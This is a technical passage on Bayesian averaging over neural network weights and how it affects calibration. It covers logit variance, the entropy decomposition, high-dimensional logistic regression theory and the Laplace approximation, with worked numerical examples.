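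Averaging lowers a saturated probability substantially only when the variance of the logit is very large. At $m = 10$, a variance of 1 changes the confidence only from 0.99995 to 0.9998, and lowering it to 0.9 takes a variance of about 50, or a standard deviation of 7. Averaging can still help when training keeps increasing the logits, because if every plausible network's logits grow by the same factor, the spread between them grows too. For example, doubling all logits in the last row of the table gives $m = 8$ and $v = 40$. A single network's confidence rises from 0.982 to 0.9997, while the averaged confidence rises only from 0.858 to 0.876. If the scale grows without limit, every network's probability goes to 0 or 1, and the average becomes the fraction of weight settings that predict the class. Here that fraction is 0.897, because about 10% of weight settings predict the other class.

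### What happens to the predicted class

The formula divides $m$ by a positive number, so the sign of the logit stays the same. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, prove that if a Gaussian over the weights is centered on the trained weights, the averaged probability is 0.5 exactly where the trained network's is. Their proof uses the approximate formula and treats the network as linear in its weights near the trained ones. The pairing argument gives the same result for the exact integral if the distribution of the logit is symmetric around $m$.

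Kristiadi and colleagues consider it an advantage that adding the Gaussian to a trained network cannot reduce its accuracy. It can't increase accuracy either, because this kind of averaging makes a wrong prediction less confident without correcting it. For example, if the network gives the wrong class a logit of 4, a variance of 1,000 still leaves that class with a probability of 0.55.

Averaging can change a decision without changing the predicted class, because many decisions use a threshold other than one half. Sadatsafavi and Riley consider a doctor who should treat a patient when the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm. Both are linear in the probability of the outcome, so a doctor who is unsure of that probability should compare its posterior average with the threshold. The probability from the single best set of coefficients can fall on the other side of the threshold from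 this average.

With more than two classes, averaging over weights can change the predicted class even if all the logits are Gaussian. Suppose one class has a logit of exactly 1, while two others have independent logits with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The first class has the highest mean logit, so a network with the mean weights predicts it. But its logit is the highest only when both uncertain logits are below 1, and its averaged probability is about 0.29, compared with 0.35 for each of the others.

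The softmax average has no closed form either. *Laplace Redux* (2021) describes a common extension of the two-class formula, due to Gibbs, which divides each logit by its own factor $\sqrt{1 + \pi v_k/8}$ before applying softmax. This extension ignores correlations between logits, and it can be badly wrong even when there are none. Suppose one class has a logit with mean 4 and variance 10, and the other has a logit of exactly 3.5. Their difference has mean 0.5 and variance 10, so the two-class formula gives the first class a probability of 0.556. Gibbs's version gives it 0.155, because softmax depends only on differences between logits, and dividing the logits by different factors distorts those differences.

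Sampling avoids this problem but takes more computation as the number of classes grows. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, instead train their networks without softmax. These networks apply a sigmoid or $\Phi$ to each logit, then divide each result by the sum of the results. The one-dimensional formula then works for each class, and the only further approximation is to divide the average numerator by the average sum.

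### Networks that disagree

The posterior of a deep network has many modes, so the logit's distribution need not be symmetric around the value that one trained network gives. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) applies the Gaussian formula within each mode and averages the results, weighted by each mode's share of the posterior. Suppose the trained network is in a mode with 30% of the posterior, where $m = 4$ and $v = 1$, and the other modes all have $m = -2$ and $v = 1$. The first mode gives the class a probability of 0.967 and the others give it 0.155. The weighted average is 0.40, so the predicted class changes. This can happen even when training has found the highest peak, because a narrow peak may contain little of the posterior probability.

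If three networks give one of two classes the probabilities 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, and are averaged equally, the result is 0.663. If the first two networks are right, averaging corrects the mistake the third would have made alone. If they are wrong, the average also predicts the wrong class, but its log loss is 1.09, compared with 4.61 for each of those two networks alone.

If all three networks instead give the same wrong class a probability of 0.99, the average is still 0.99 and the loss is still 4.61. Adding more networks would help only if some of them gave the true class a higher probability. Wilson makes the same point about computing the average, where a second weight setting that fits the data well adds little if its predictions are nearly the same as the first one's.

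### Splitting the entropy

An averaged probability of 0.663 can also arise when all three networks give 0.663. The average alone does not distinguish this from the case of disagreement, but one can separate them with the entropy, $H[p] = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y)$. According to *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024), the entropy of the averaged prediction is the most widely accepted measure of total predictive uncertainty. Write $p(y \mid w)$ for the prediction with weights $w$ and $\bar{p}(y)$ for its average over the posterior. Because $\bar{p}$ is an average, the expectation can move outside the sum:

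$$H[\bar{p}] = -\sum_y \bar{p}(y) \log \bar{p}(y) = \mathbb{E}_w\Bigl[-\sum_y p(y \mid w) \log \bar{p}(y)\Bigr]$$

Adding and subtracting $\log p(y \mid w)$ inside the brackets splits this in two:

$$H[\bar{p}] = \mathbb{E}_w\bigl[H[p(\cdot \mid w)]\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_w\Bigl[\sum_y p(y \mid w) \log \frac{p(y \mid w)}{\bar{p}(y)}\Bigr]$$

The first term is the expected entropy of the individual predictions, the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the individual predictions from their average. It is never negative and is zero only if all the predictions agree. It also equals the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much knowing the weights would reduce uncertainty about the label. Researchers use it to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The examples with three networks split as follows, in bits.

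| Probabilities from the three networks | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.663 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 0.663, 0.663, 0.663 | 0.663 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The last row would be the same whether the three predictions were all correct or all shared the same mistake, so low mutual information is no evidence that a prediction is right. With a single set of weights, mutual information is zero for every input by construction, as *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) points out for its own baseline.

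The identity is accepted, but researchers disagree about whether its terms measure uncertainty well. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that neither the two parts nor their sum is a suitable measure. One objection is that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. If someone knows nothing about the probability $p$ of a label and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the mutual information is 0.28 bits. It rises to 1 bit for someone who knows that $p$ is either 0 or 1 and treats those two values as equally likely.

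*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) prefers a split of the variance, which for each class reads

$$\bar{p}(1 - \bar{p}) = \mathbb{E}_w\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr] + \text{Var}_w[p]$$

The paper presents this version as free of the defects of mutual information. But in the example above, the variance of $p$ is 1/12 under complete ignorance and 1/4 when $p$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so variance ranks the two cases in the same order as mutual information.

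*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) gives a condition under which the split describes the real noise in the labels. Among all inputs that get the same set of predictions, the spread of the true label probabilities has to match the predicted spread. Ordinary calibration is weaker because it constrains only their average.

### When the exact average is calibrated

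None of this guarantees that an averaged probability is right. A guarantee exists under two assumptions: the true weights $w^*$ are a random draw from the prior, and all labels, in training and afterwards, follow the likelihood with those weights. Let $q = p(y = 1 \mid x, D)$ be the exact Bayesian model average for a new input $x$ after training data $D$. Under the two assumptions, $q$ is the actual conditional probability that $y = 1$ given $x$ and $D$. For any value $c$ it follows that

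$$P(y = 1 \mid q = c) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[P(y = 1 \mid x, D) \,\big|\, q = c\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[q \mid q = c] = c$$

The first step averages over all combinations of $x$ and $D$ that give the prediction $c$, and the second uses the fact that $P(y = 1 \mid x, D)$ is $q$. With more classes, the same argument works for the event that the predicted class is right. *Bayesian Classification and Regression with High Dimensional Features* (2007) proves a version for ranges of predicted probabilities. In that paper, calibration means an average over both datasets and true parameters drawn from the prior, so it isn't guaranteed for each set of true parameters separately.

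A coin with an unknown probability of heads illustrates the guarantee. Suppose the prior is uniform from 0 to 1 and the first toss comes up heads. The posterior density is highest at a heads probability of 1, so the MAP estimate predicts heads with certainty, while averaging over the posterior gives a probability of 2/3. If one draws many coins from this prior and keeps those whose first toss is heads, about two thirds of them will come up heads on the second toss, so the posterior average is calibrated and the MAP estimate is overconfident.

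If the prior is wrong, the averaged probability can be too high or too low. After one head, the averaged probability of another is 2/3. If every coin is in fact fair, this is too high, because the true probability is 1/2. If every coin has either two heads or two tails, the next toss is certain to be heads, so 2/3 is too low. More tosses correct either error, because this prior puts some probability near every possible probability of heads.

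A wrong likelihood is harder to correct. Suppose someone records the single toss ten times and treats the copies as independent. The posterior is then much too narrow and its average is 11/12, although the second toss still comes up heads only two thirds of the time. If no parameter setting describes the data, collecting more data does not help, and *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) states that Bayesian posteriors are then generally not calibrated. Experiments that sample the posteriors of deep networks suggest that at least one of the two assumptions fails for these networks.

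The proof does not require test inputs to resemble the training inputs. It holds for blurred photographs too, if their labels follow the same likelihood and the choice of photographs reveals nothing further about $w^*$. If blur changes how labels depend on the image, the guarantee no longer holds. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) states the general rule that an optimal classifier is calibrated for the distribution it is optimal for, but not necessarily for others. The earlier case of a chest X-ray given to an animal classifier violates the second assumption.

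Even with a correct prior and likelihood, the guarantee holds only for the exact average. An approximation that makes the posterior too narrow can make predictions overconfident again, and the coin's MAP estimate is the extreme case of such an approximation.

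## Logistic regression, where the point estimate and the exact average can be compared

Logistic regression is a single-layer classifier whose logit is a weighted sum of the inputs, $z = w \cdot x$. Nobody can compute the exact Bayesian average for a deep network, so it is hard to tell how much of its overconfidence comes from using one setting of the weights. For logistic regression on simulated data, formulas give the fitted model's confidence, the exact average and the true probability, at least when the dataset is large.

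### Overconfidence with the right model and plenty of data

Bai and colleagues assume that the logistic model is correct. Each input $x$ has $d$ independent standard Gaussian components, and its label is 1 with probability $\sigma(w^* \cdot x)$, where $w^*$ are the true weights. Training finds the weights $\hat{w}$ that minimise the cross-entropy on $n$ examples, without weight decay. There are many more examples than weights, so the data are not separable and the fitted weights stay finite.

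Bai and colleagues let $n$ and $d$ grow together at a fixed ratio. They prove that if $d/n$ is small enough, the fitted classifier is overconfident at every level $p$ between 0.5 and 1:

$$p - P(y = 1 \mid \text{prediction } p) \approx C_p \cdot \frac{d}{n}, \qquad C_p > 0$$

The constant $C_p$ depends on the confidence level $p$ and on the length of $w^*$. When $w^*$ has length 1, the formula gives $C_{0.9} \approx 1.3$. Predictions made with 90% confidence are then right about 88.7% of the time with 100 examples per weight, and about 83% of the time with 20.

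This effect doesn't appear in textbook theory, which assumes that $d$ stays fixed while $n$ grows. In that case the calibration error is mostly random, of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, and about as likely to be positive as negative. When $d$ grows with $n$, the random part vanishes and a systematic error remains.

### A longer vector in the wrong direction

The size of the error depends on only two properties of the fitted weights: their length and the angle $\theta$ between $\hat{w}$ and $w^*$. Suppose the classifier predicts $p$ for some input, so that its logit is $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This fixes the component of the input along $\hat{w}$ at $z / \lVert \hat{w} \rVert$, but says nothing about the components in other directions, which are still standard Gaussian. The true weights have a part of length $\lVert w^* \rVert \cos\theta$ along $\hat{w}$ and a part of length $\lVert w^* \rVert \sin\theta$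 at right angles to it. The true logit is therefore Gaussian, and averaging the sigmoid over it gives the accuracy:

$$P(y = 1 \mid \text{prediction } p) = \mathbb{E}_Z\!\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert w^* \rVert}{\lVert \hat{w} \rVert} \cos\theta \cdot z + \lVert w^* \rVert \sin\theta \cdot Z\right)\right]$$

Here $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. If the fitted vector is too long, the ratio of the lengths is below 1, and the true logit is on average smaller than the fitted one. An error in the angle shrinks the average true logit further, by the factor $\cos\theta$, and spreads the true logit around that average. As in the last section, this spread moves the averaged probability towards one half.

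Suppose the true length is 2, the fitted length is 2.5 (a ratio of 0.8) and the cosine is 0.9. A prediction of 0.90 has a logit of 2.197. The true logit then has mean $0.8 \times 0.9 \times 2.197 = 1.58$ and variance $4 \times (1 - 0.81) = 0.76$, and averaging the sigmoid over it gives an accuracy of 0.80. The table shows the accuracy at several predicted probabilities, with each error alone and with both.

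| Prediction | Accuracy with length error only | Accuracy with angle error only | Accuracy with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

At 0.99 the gap is only four percentage points, but the classifier is wrong about five times as often as it predicts.

Both errors arise because the model fits some of the noise in the training labels. When $d/n$ is small, the fitted weights are approximately the true weights multiplied by a factor slightly above 1, plus random noise in the other directions. The scaling and this noise both lengthen the weight vector, and the noise also changes its direction.

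### Simulations, photographs and an exception

Bai and colleagues checked the theorem with $d = 100$, a true weight vector of length 1, and between 400 and 10,000 examples. The fitted models were overconfident at every sample size, and more so with fewer examples. The average of five simulated calibration curves nearly matched the theoretical curve, even with 400 examples, or four per weight.

They also fitted logistic regression to the pixels of 25,000 photographs from the first five classes of CIFAR-10. These inputs are not Gaussian and a linear model is not correct for them, but the classifier was again overconfident. To make a linear model correct, the researchers drew new labels at random from the fitted model and trained another classifier on them. This classifier was more overconfident than the one trained on the real labels. A classifier can therefore be overconfident even when its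 model is correct and too small to memorise the training data.

It does depend on the shape of the curve that turns logits into probabilities. If the curve is convex where the sigmoid is concave, spreading the true logit raises the average probability instead of lowering it. Bai and colleagues constructed such a curve:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{z - \sin z}{4\pi} \quad \text{for } |z| \le 2\pi$$

Beyond that range it is 0 or 1. With this curve and a matching loss, the fitted classifier is underconfident only for predictions between 0.50 and about 0.51. No curve of this kind can produce underconfidence at every confidence level, because a curve that rises from one half to 1 cannot be convex throughout.

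### Three confidences for the same input

Bai and colleagues compare the fitted classifier with the truth, but not with the Bayesian average. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) add that comparison in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*. They draw the true weights from a standard Gaussian prior and use a probit model, in which the label is 1 with probability $\Phi(w^* \cdot x/\tau)$ and $\tau$ sets the amount of label noise. Again, $n$ and $d$ grow together.

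In this model, an iterative algorithm called generalised approximate message passing computes the average without computationally intensive sampling, and Clarté and colleagues prove that its result is correct for individual inputs as $d$ grows. This lets them compare, for the same input, the true probability, the exact Bayesian average (which they call Bayes-optimal) and the confidence of ordinary logistic regression.

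Each of these probabilities is a fixed S-shaped function of one logit: that of the true weights, of the posterior mean weights or of the fitted logistic weights. Over random test inputs, the three logits are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & q & a \\ q & q & a \\ a & a & b \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $q$ and $b$ are the squared lengths of the posterior mean and the logistic weights, each divided by $d$, and $a$ measures how closely the logistic weights align with the true ones. All three come from solving a small set of equations that depend only on $n/d$, the label noise and the penalty on the weights.

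The entry $q$ appears both as the variance of the posterior mean's logit and as its covariance with the true logit. This is because the true weights are statistically indistinguishable from a draw from the posterior. If the posterior mean's logit is $u$, the true logit therefore has mean exactly $u$, with variance $1 - q$. Averaging the probit curve over this Gaussian gives

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{true logit}}{\tau}\right) \Big|\, u\right] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + 1 - q}}\right)$$

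The right-hand side is also the probability that the Bayesian average assigns, so the average is calibrated at every level, in agreement with the general proof. When the logistic classifier gives a logit of $z$, the true logit has mean $(a/b)\,z$. If the classifier is overconfident because its weights are too long, $a/b$ is too small for its prediction to be right.

In the earlier example, a posterior mean with the same cosine of 0.9 would have a length of $2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$, whereas the fitted vector has a length of 2.5. The exact average therefore differs from the point estimate because it is centred on a shorter vector and includes the remaining spread. A Gaussian centred on the fitted weights includes only the spread. With the same variance of 0.76, it would lower the confidence from 0.90 to 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the exact average. It would need a variance of about 3.9 to reach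 0.80.

With ten examples per weight and $\tau = 0.5$, logistic regression with almost no penalty is clearly overconfident and the Bayesian average is not. Their test errors are nearly the same, at 17.4% for logistic regression and 17.3% for the average. Even a classifier with the true weights would get 14.8% wrong because of label noise.

### The strength of the penalty

Adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert w \rVert^2$, known as weight decay, shortens the fitted weight vector. Clarté and colleagues find that logistic regression goes from overconfident to underconfident as $\lambda$ increases, so for any given confidence level, some intermediate value of $\lambda$ makes the model calibrated. The practical question is whether the usual ways of choosing $\lambda$ come close to that value.

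They compare the $\lambda$ that minimises the number of test errors with the one that minimises the test loss. For $\tau = 0.5$, the resulting error rates differ by only about one in 10,000. The confidences differ much more. For most combinations of sample size and noise, tuning for the loss gives much less overconfidence than tuning for the number of errors, and with few examples it gives slight underconfidence. With many examples and noisy labels, tuning for the loss gives more overconfidence.

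A Bayesian might instead set $\lambda$ to match the prior. Clarté and colleagues tried this with labels from a logistic model, so the fitted weights were the MAP estimate under the correct prior and likelihood. The MAP estimate was still overconfident, with a higher expected calibration error than either tuned model. This is the clearest evidence here that a point estimate can itself cause overconfidence, since the exact average under the same prior and likelihood is calibrated. Tuning $\lambda$ for test error or test loss gave larger values than the prior implied, so a stronger penalty partly compensated for not averaging over the weights.

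More data fixes this problem only if the model matches how the labels were generated. With logistic labels, the calibration error at levels 0.75, 0.90 and 0.99 fell almost exactly in proportion to $d/n$, up to 10,000 examples per weight. With probit labels, logistic regression fits a curve of slightly the wrong shape, so its calibration error levels off above zero. At $\tau = 0.5$ and with unlimited data, the model is calibrated only at level 0.937. It is overconfident below that level and underconfident above it.

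### Calibrated on average, wrong on individual inputs

Suppose a classifier gives many inputs a probability of 0.75, and the true probability is 0.95 for half of them and 0.55 for the rest. The classifier is calibrated at that level because the true probabilities average 0.75, but it is off by 0.20 on every input. To measure such errors, Clarté and colleagues take all inputs to which logistic regression gives the same confidence and compute how much the true probability, or the Bayesian average, varies among them.

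The true probability varies much more than the Bayesian average does. No method can capture all of this variation, because the training data do not determine the true weights. Even the Bayesian average, which is calibrated, misses some of it. With one example for every ten weights, the average stays close to 0.5 for most inputs, whatever their true probabilities are. Failing to capture the variation in the Bayesian average itself is avoidable, because a better use of the same data would separate inputs with different averages.

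Better calibration does not always reduce this avoidable part. In the two plotted settings, one with label noise and one without, tuning $\lambda$ for the loss gave better calibration than tuning it for the error rate over most sample sizes, but the Bayesian average varied more among inputs with the same confidence. A calibration measure alone would favour the loss-tuned model, even though its ranking of the inputs is somewhat further from the best ranking.

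### More weights than inputs

In these models the number of weights equals the number of input components, so adding weights also makes the true problem harder. A follow-up by the same group, *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022), separates these effects using the random features model, a simple stand-in for a wide network. This model passes the inputs through a layer of random, fixed weights and trains only the last layer, so the number of features can grow while the data stay the same.

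With almost no penalty, calibration is worst when there are just enough features to separate the training data. Predictions made with probability 0.75 are then right only half the time. Adding more features improves calibration, so overconfidence does not always grow with the number of weights. Tuning the penalty for accuracy removes the peak in test error at this point, but not the peak in calibration error.

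The study also compares several ways of averaging. Empirical Bayes averages over the posterior of the last layer with a Gaussian prior. The prior's width can be chosen by maximising the evidence, which is the probability that the model as a whole gives to the training labels. The Laplace approximation averages over a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, whose width is set by the curvature of the loss. The table describes the main setting, with two examples per input component and noisy labels.

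| Method | Test error | Calibration at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| One weight setting, penalty tuned for accuracy | Lowest of the practical methods | Overconfident |
| One weight setting, penalty tuned for loss | Slightly higher | Changes from over- to underconfident as features are added |
| Empirical Bayes, prior matching the accuracy-tuned penalty | Almost the same as the first row | Overconfident |
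| Empirical Bayes, prior chosen by the evidence | Very close to the second row | Very close to calibrated |
| Laplace approximation | Same as the trained weights it starts from | Always less confident than those weights |
| First row plus temperature scaling | Same as the first row | Off by about 0.1 percentage points |

Averaging alone does not prevent overconfidence. Both versions of empirical Bayes average over a full posterior, but the one with the wrong prior width is overconfident.

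The Laplace approximation improves calibration when the trained weights are very overconfident and worsens it when they are already calibrated. In a second setting, with ten examples per input component and no added label noise, it was underconfident once there were enough features, even with almost no penalty. Clarté and colleagues call it an unreliable way to control calibration. Their formula for the approximation's width relies on a conjecture, but it matched their numerical experiments well.

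They recommend tuning the penalty for accuracy and then applying temperature scaling, which gave the lowest practical error and good calibration. Empirical Bayes was slightly better calibrated, but it requires sampling from a large posterior. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) supports handling accuracy and calibration in separate steps. It splits the loss of regularised logistic regression into calibration error and refinement error, which is what remains after the best possible recalibration, and the two respond differently to the penalty.

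### Correcting the point estimate without a posterior

The formula with the length and the angle also suggests a direct repair. If one knew the angle between the fitted and the true weights, one could calculate the accuracy at each level and report that instead. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, show how to estimate the angle from the data without knowing a prior. With the true weights scaled to length 1, their predictor is

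$$\mathbb{E}_Z\!\left[\sigma\!\left(\cos\hat\theta \cdot \frac{\hat{w} \cdot x}{\lVert \hat{w} \rVert} + \sin\hat\theta \cdot Z\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the curve that generated the labels. The method requires knowing $\sigma$, and the formula applies to inputs with independent standard components. The predictor adds more noise to the logit when the alignment is worse. Li and Sur prove that the predictor is calibrated when $n$ and $d$ are large, and that no other function of the fitted logit is closer to the true probabilities. *Proportional-limit asymptotics for Diaconis-Ylvisaker-penalised logistic regression with fitted intercept* (2026) derives the same two properties for a model that also fits an intercept.

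Platt scaling, a common correction, multiplies the logit by one number and adds another, both chosen on held-out data. Li and Sur prove that if the labels follow a probit model, Platt scaling converges to their angle-based predictor as the held-out set grows. In a test with image features from a pretrained network and simulated labels, the ECE was 12.4% before correction and 2.0% with the angle-based predictor. Platt scaling reduced it to 5.6% with 100 held-out examples and 2.6% with 500. However, Li and Sur used the true angle, which nobody would know in practice, because their estimate of it was unstable on real features.

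### Differences from deep networks

The calibrated average in these models uses the prior from which the true weights were drawn and the exact amount of label noise. Nobody knows either for a deep network, and a Gaussian prior on its weights is chosen mostly for convenience. The overconfident version of empirical Bayes shows that a wrong prior width alone can matter when everything else is nearly right.

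The features are also fixed. Logistic regression with a Gaussian prior has a posterior with a single peak, and so does the random features model, because only its last layer is trained. A deep network also learns its features, and different modes of its posterior may correspond to different features. Clarté and colleagues list the lack of feature learning and the assumption of Gaussian inputs as limitations of their work.

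In many dimensions, these Gaussian inputs all have nearly the same length, so the posterior variance of the logit is nearly the same for every input. This variance appears as the constant $1 - q$ in the formula for the exact average. Averaging then amounts to dividing the posterior mean's logit by one number. Temperature scaling also divides logits by one number, so it is unsurprising that it does almost as well. In a deep network the logit variance can differ greatly between inputs, and when it does, dividing every logit by the same number cannot replace averaging.

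## A Gaussian around one trained network

Estimating how much a deep network's logit varies for each input requires at least an approximate posterior over the weights. The Laplace approximation builds one from an already trained network. It uses a Gaussian centred on the trained weights that is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where the loss stays flat. MacKay applied the method to neural networks in the early 1990s, and its main attraction is still that it needs no retraining.

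### From trained weights to a probability

Ordinary training with weight decay supplies the centre of the Gaussian, the MAP estimate $\hat{w}$. Near this point, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the log posterior. The first-order term vanishes because the slope is zero at a peak, which leaves

$$\log p(w \mid D) \approx \log p(\hat{w} \mid D) - \frac{1}{2} (w - \hat{w})^\top \left(H + \frac{1}{s^2} I\right) (w - \hat{w})$$

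Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the summed training loss, with a row and a column for every weight, $s^2$ is the prior variance and $I$ is the identity matrix. The exponential of this quadratic is a Gaussian with covariance

$$\Sigma = \left(H + \frac{1}{s^2} I\right)^{-1}$$

The next step is to compute $H$. Training rarely stops exactly at a peak, so the true second derivatives can be negative in some directions, and no Gaussian can represent that. Practitioners therefore use the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature. With two classes it is

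$$H \approx \sum_{n} p_n (1 - p_n)\, g_n g_n^\top$$

where $p_n$ is the predicted probability for training input $n$ and $g_n$ is the gradient of its logit with respect to the weights. One then chooses the prior variance and inverts the matrix. Weight decay already implies a value for $s^2$, but many people choose a new one after training.

There are two ways to predict with the resulting Gaussian. Sampled Laplace draws weight settings from it, runs the network with each of them and averages the probabilities. Linearised Laplace replaces the network with its tangent at the trained weights:

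$$f_{\text{lin}}(x, w) = f(x, \hat{w}) + g(x)^\top (w - \hat{w})$$

The logit is then exactly Gaussian, with mean $f(x, \hat{w})$ and variance $v = g(x)^\top \Sigma\, g(x)$, and the averaging formula turns these two numbers into a probability. Immer and colleagues argued for this version in 2021. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) explains their argument. The Gauss–Newton matrix is the exact curvature of the linearised network, so for consistency a Gaussian with that curvature should be used with the linearised network's predictions.

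### How much of the curvature to keep

For a network with 10 million weights, $H$ has $10^{14}$ entries and would take up about 400 terabytes. All practical versions simplify it.

The diagonal version keeps one number per weight and ignores correlations. Suppose two weights always receive the same input, so the data determine their sum but not their difference. If every entry of the curvature matrix is 100 and the prior variance is 1, the full matrix gives the sum a variance of 0.01 and the difference a variance of 2. The diagonal version gives both a variance of 0.02, which is twice too large where the data are informative and 100 times too small where they are not. With 1,000 weights sharing the same input, the diagonal version would give their sum a variance of 9.9, while the full matrix would still give 0.01.

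The Kronecker-factored version treats each layer separately, ignoring correlations between layers. It approximates a layer's curvature by the Kronecker product of two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, so its full curvature matrix has 69 billion entries, while the two factors together have about 524,000. The factors retain some of the correlations within the layer. The product is exact for a single training example, but the layer's curvature combines many examples, and a sum of such products is generally not a Kronecker product.

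The last-layer version holds all earlier layers fixed, which turns the problem into Bayesian logistic regression on the features the network has learned. The logit is linear in these weights, so sampling and linearising give the same distribution of logits. Even a 152-layer ResNet has only 2,048 features before its last layer, so for a single logit the matrix to invert is 2,048 × 2,048, which is easy. With 1,000 classes the matrix has about two million rows, so a Kronecker factorisation is still useful. Gillis and Trappenberg note that most of the practical Laplace variants are last-layer ones. People also apply the method to the adapters used to fine-tune language models, which are another small set of weights.

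Kristiadi and colleagues timed three versions on an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Their all-layer versions predicted slowly because they sampled 20 complete networks.

| Version | Seconds to fit | Seconds to predict the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | – | 1.2 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 23.0 | 1.7 |
| Diagonal Laplace, all layers | 22.9 | 100.0 |
| Kronecker-factored Laplace, all layers | 78.1 | 151.0 |

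### Saturated predictions leave the width to the prior

The factor $p_n(1-p_n)$ in the curvature equals 0.25 when the predicted probability is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when it is 0.999. Training drives the predictions on the training set towards 0 and 1, which shrinks the curvature that is supposed to set the width of the Gaussian.

Take a model with one weight and 1,000 training inputs that all have a single feature equal to 1. The logit is then the weight itself, and the posterior variance is

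$$\frac{1}{1000\, p(1-p) + 1/s^2}$$

| Predicted probability $p$ | Curvature from the data | Posterior variance if $s^2 = 1$ | Posterior variance if $s^2 = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.092 | 0.101 |
| 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.99999 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 50 |

The data determine the Gaussian's width at $p = 0.9$, where the prior has little effect, but at $p = 0.99999$ the width depends almost entirely on the prior. For another input of the same kind, the averaging formula gives a probability of 0.9999 if the prior variance is 1 and 0.93 if it is 100.

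In the table, the prior variance can differ from the one used in training. If the two are equal and all 1,000 labels are positive, the slope at the peak is zero when $1000(1-p) = w/s^2$. Substituting this into the expression for the posterior variance gives $s^2/(1 + pw)$. With $s^2 = 1$, the trained weight is 5.2 and its posterior variance is 0.16. With $s^2 = 100$, the weight is 9.3 and the variance is 9.7. Multiplying the prior variance by 100 therefore still multiplies the posterior variance by about 60.

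The Gaussian also describes the posterior poorly in this example. With $s^2 = 100$, a weight of 3.05 is two standard deviations below the centre, where the Gaussian still has 14% of its peak density. But at that weight, the probability of 1,000 positive labels is about $e^{-46}$. The loss is nearly flat around the centre at 9.3 and rises steeply at much lower weights, but the curvature at the centre doesn't reflect that rise. Averaging over the exact posterior gives the next input a probability of 0.9999, the same as the trained weight, while averaging over the Gaussian gives 0.995. The Laplace approximation therefore lowers confidence here by including weights that the data rule out. Lower confidence may still help on test inputs, where a network that fits its training set perfectly does make mistakes, but the benefit would not come from an accurate posterior.

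### Choosing the prior variance

Since the prior variance matters so much, the method for choosing it matters too. One option is to maximise the likelihood of held-out data. Another, empirical Bayes, needs no held-out data and maximises the Laplace estimate of the evidence:

$$\log p(D) \approx \log p(D \mid \hat{w}) - \frac{\lVert \hat{w} \rVert^2}{2 s^2} - \frac{1}{2} \log \det\left(I + s^2 H\right)$$

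The second term favours a wide prior, because the trained weights would be improbably large under a narrow one. The third term favours a narrow prior, especially if the curvature is high in many directions.

Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, show that this estimate depends on how the weights are scaled, even when the scaling doesn't affect the network's predictions. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights into such a unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged, but changes both $\lVert \hat{w} \rVert^2$ and $H$. For example, the regression network $w_1 \text{ReLU}(w_2 x)$ computes the same function with weights $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 1)$ as with $(0.5, 2)$. If the squared training inputs sum to the noise variance, Pal and Rai's formula gives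 a prior variance of 2.4 for the first pair and 4.5 for the second. The variance of the prediction at $x = 1$ is then 0.83 for the first pair and 0.95 for the second.

One experiment made 20 copies of a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, by randomly rescaling its weights without changing its logits. Between copies, the selected prior variance differed by a factor of up to four, and the probability for the same class of the same image differed by up to 0.26. The proposed remedy, rescaling every network to a standard balance between incoming and outgoing weights before fitting the Gaussian, made the copies agree.

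In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, Kronecker-factored Laplace over all layers was underconfident, with an average confidence of 52.6% and an accuracy of 77.4%. Rebalancing the weights before applying the approximation raised the confidence to 64.3% and reduced the ECE from 0.248 to 0.130. The imbalance in the weights therefore explains part of the underconfidence, but confidence remained 13 percentage points below accuracy.

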